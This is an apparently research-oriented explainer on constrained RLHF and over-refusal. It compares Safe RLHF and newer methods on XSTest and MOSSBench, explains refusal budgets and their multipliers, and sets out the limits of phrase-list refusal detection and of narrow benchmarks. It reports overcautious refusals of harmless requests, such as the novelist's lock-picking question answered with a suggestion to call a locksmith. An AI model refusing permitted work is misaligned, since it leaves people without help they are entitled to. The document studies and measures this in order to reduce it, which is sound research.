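*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also tested a Safe RLHF model on XSTest. Human reviewers accepted 221 of the model's 250 answers to harmless prompts, a failure rate of 11.6%, compared with 3.2% in Kim and colleagues' test. The two teams used different models and judges, and the reviewers may have rejected some answers for reasons other than refusal, so XSTest rates from different papers can't be safely compared.

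In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the reviewers judged the new method and Safe RLHF by the same standard. The new method produced 25 failures on harmless prompts, against 29 for Safe RLHF, and 9 improper answers to the 200 harmful prompts, against 21. The difference on harmless prompts could be chance, but safety improved without a visible increase in refusals. A better cost model can do this by separating dangerous answers from those that merely contain alarming words, a separation that changing the threshold on a fixed cost model can't improve.

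### A second limit, on refusals

Since the cost threshold says nothing about refusals, one remedy is to limit them separately:

maximise E[R] subject to E[harm] ≤ ε_h on harmful prompts and E[refusal] ≤ ε_r on harmless prompts

Each limit gets its own multiplier. In the frozen program example, the model refuses 35% of the time at λ = 0.70. Reducing this to 10% requires a penalty of about 1.6 on refusals. The penalty rises if the model refuses too often and falls if it doesn't.

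The two limits can conflict if the developer averages cost over all prompts, as Safe RLHF does. Suppose 80% of prompts are harmless, the cost limit is −3 and the refusal limit is 10%. At the refusal limit, the harmless prompts have an average cost of −2.2. Even if the model refused every risky prompt, at an average cost of −4, the overall average would be 0.8 × (−2.2) + 0.2 × (−4) = −2.56, which is above the cost limit. No model could satisfy both limits, so both multipliers would climb to their caps. Han's separate averages avoid this conflict, although shared weights can still link the two rates.

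Han's results don't show that a refusal budget prevents over-refusal, because the budget was never needed. With calibrated scores, the model refused far fewer than 10% of benign queries, and the refusal multiplier ended at or near 0. When Han removed the refusal budget from a run with uncalibrated scores, the model refused 3 of the 100 queries, within the range of the runs with the budget. The low refusal rate more likely came from the ordinary reward on benign prompts, which already favoured useful answers over refusals. A proper test would need a model that refuses too much at the start, or a harm budget tight enough to cause over-refusal.

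A refusal budget is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a limit on average cost. A budget of 10% allows a model to refuse every question about medication if those questions make up 10% of the harmless prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses this by constraining each prompt in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The constraints require a high probability of refusal for unsafe content and a low probability for every safe prompt.

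That approach depends on recognising refusals, which it does by checking whether an answer begins with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "i'm sorry" or "i cannot". The rule takes little compute and is easy to check. But it would count "I'm sorry to hear about your father" as a refusal, and it would miss a polite change of subject. It would also miss an example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, where a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told to call a locksmith or wait.

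*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards the model for answering harmless prompts instead of setting a numeric limit on refusals. The reward on those prompts is the average of a helpfulness score from a reward model and a refusal score from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini gives a yes-or-no label and counts only direct refusals, so it may miss partial ones, where the model hedges or leaves out key details. The paper also includes a prompt for a separate judge that rates refusal severity from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests), with partial refusals rated 2. Because the two reward scores have fixed, equal weights, the developer finds out the refusal rate only after training.

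### Why one low refusal rate isn't enough

If the reward and cost models stay the same, tightening a binding cost limit lowers the best achievable reward after the penalty for drifting. A refusal benchmark may not capture this loss, because the model might give shorter or vaguer answers, or refuse more of the borderline requests that the benchmark leaves out. Han's models also answered 300 general questions about images as accurately as before and refused none, which rules out a broad loss of ability. But those questions weren't borderline, so they are unlikely to reveal over-refusal.

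The measured over-refusal rate can depend heavily on the benchmark. With Han's safety prompt, the model refused 25 of the 100 MOSSBench queries but only 7.3% of a pooled set of 400 benign queries. If the 400 include those 100, the model refused only about 4 of the other 300. A developer who had tested on those 300 alone would have seen a refusal rate of about 1% and concluded that the prompt caused almost no over-refusal.

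Training on prompts similar to the test can also make the refusal rate look better than it is. Han trained on 200 MOSSBench queries and tested on the remaining 100. Refusals also stayed below 1% on 300 safe situations from a second benchmark that was not used in training, which is reassuring. But the model with the safety prompt apparently did nearly as well on queries outside MOSSBench, so the second benchmark may be too easy to reveal over-refusal.
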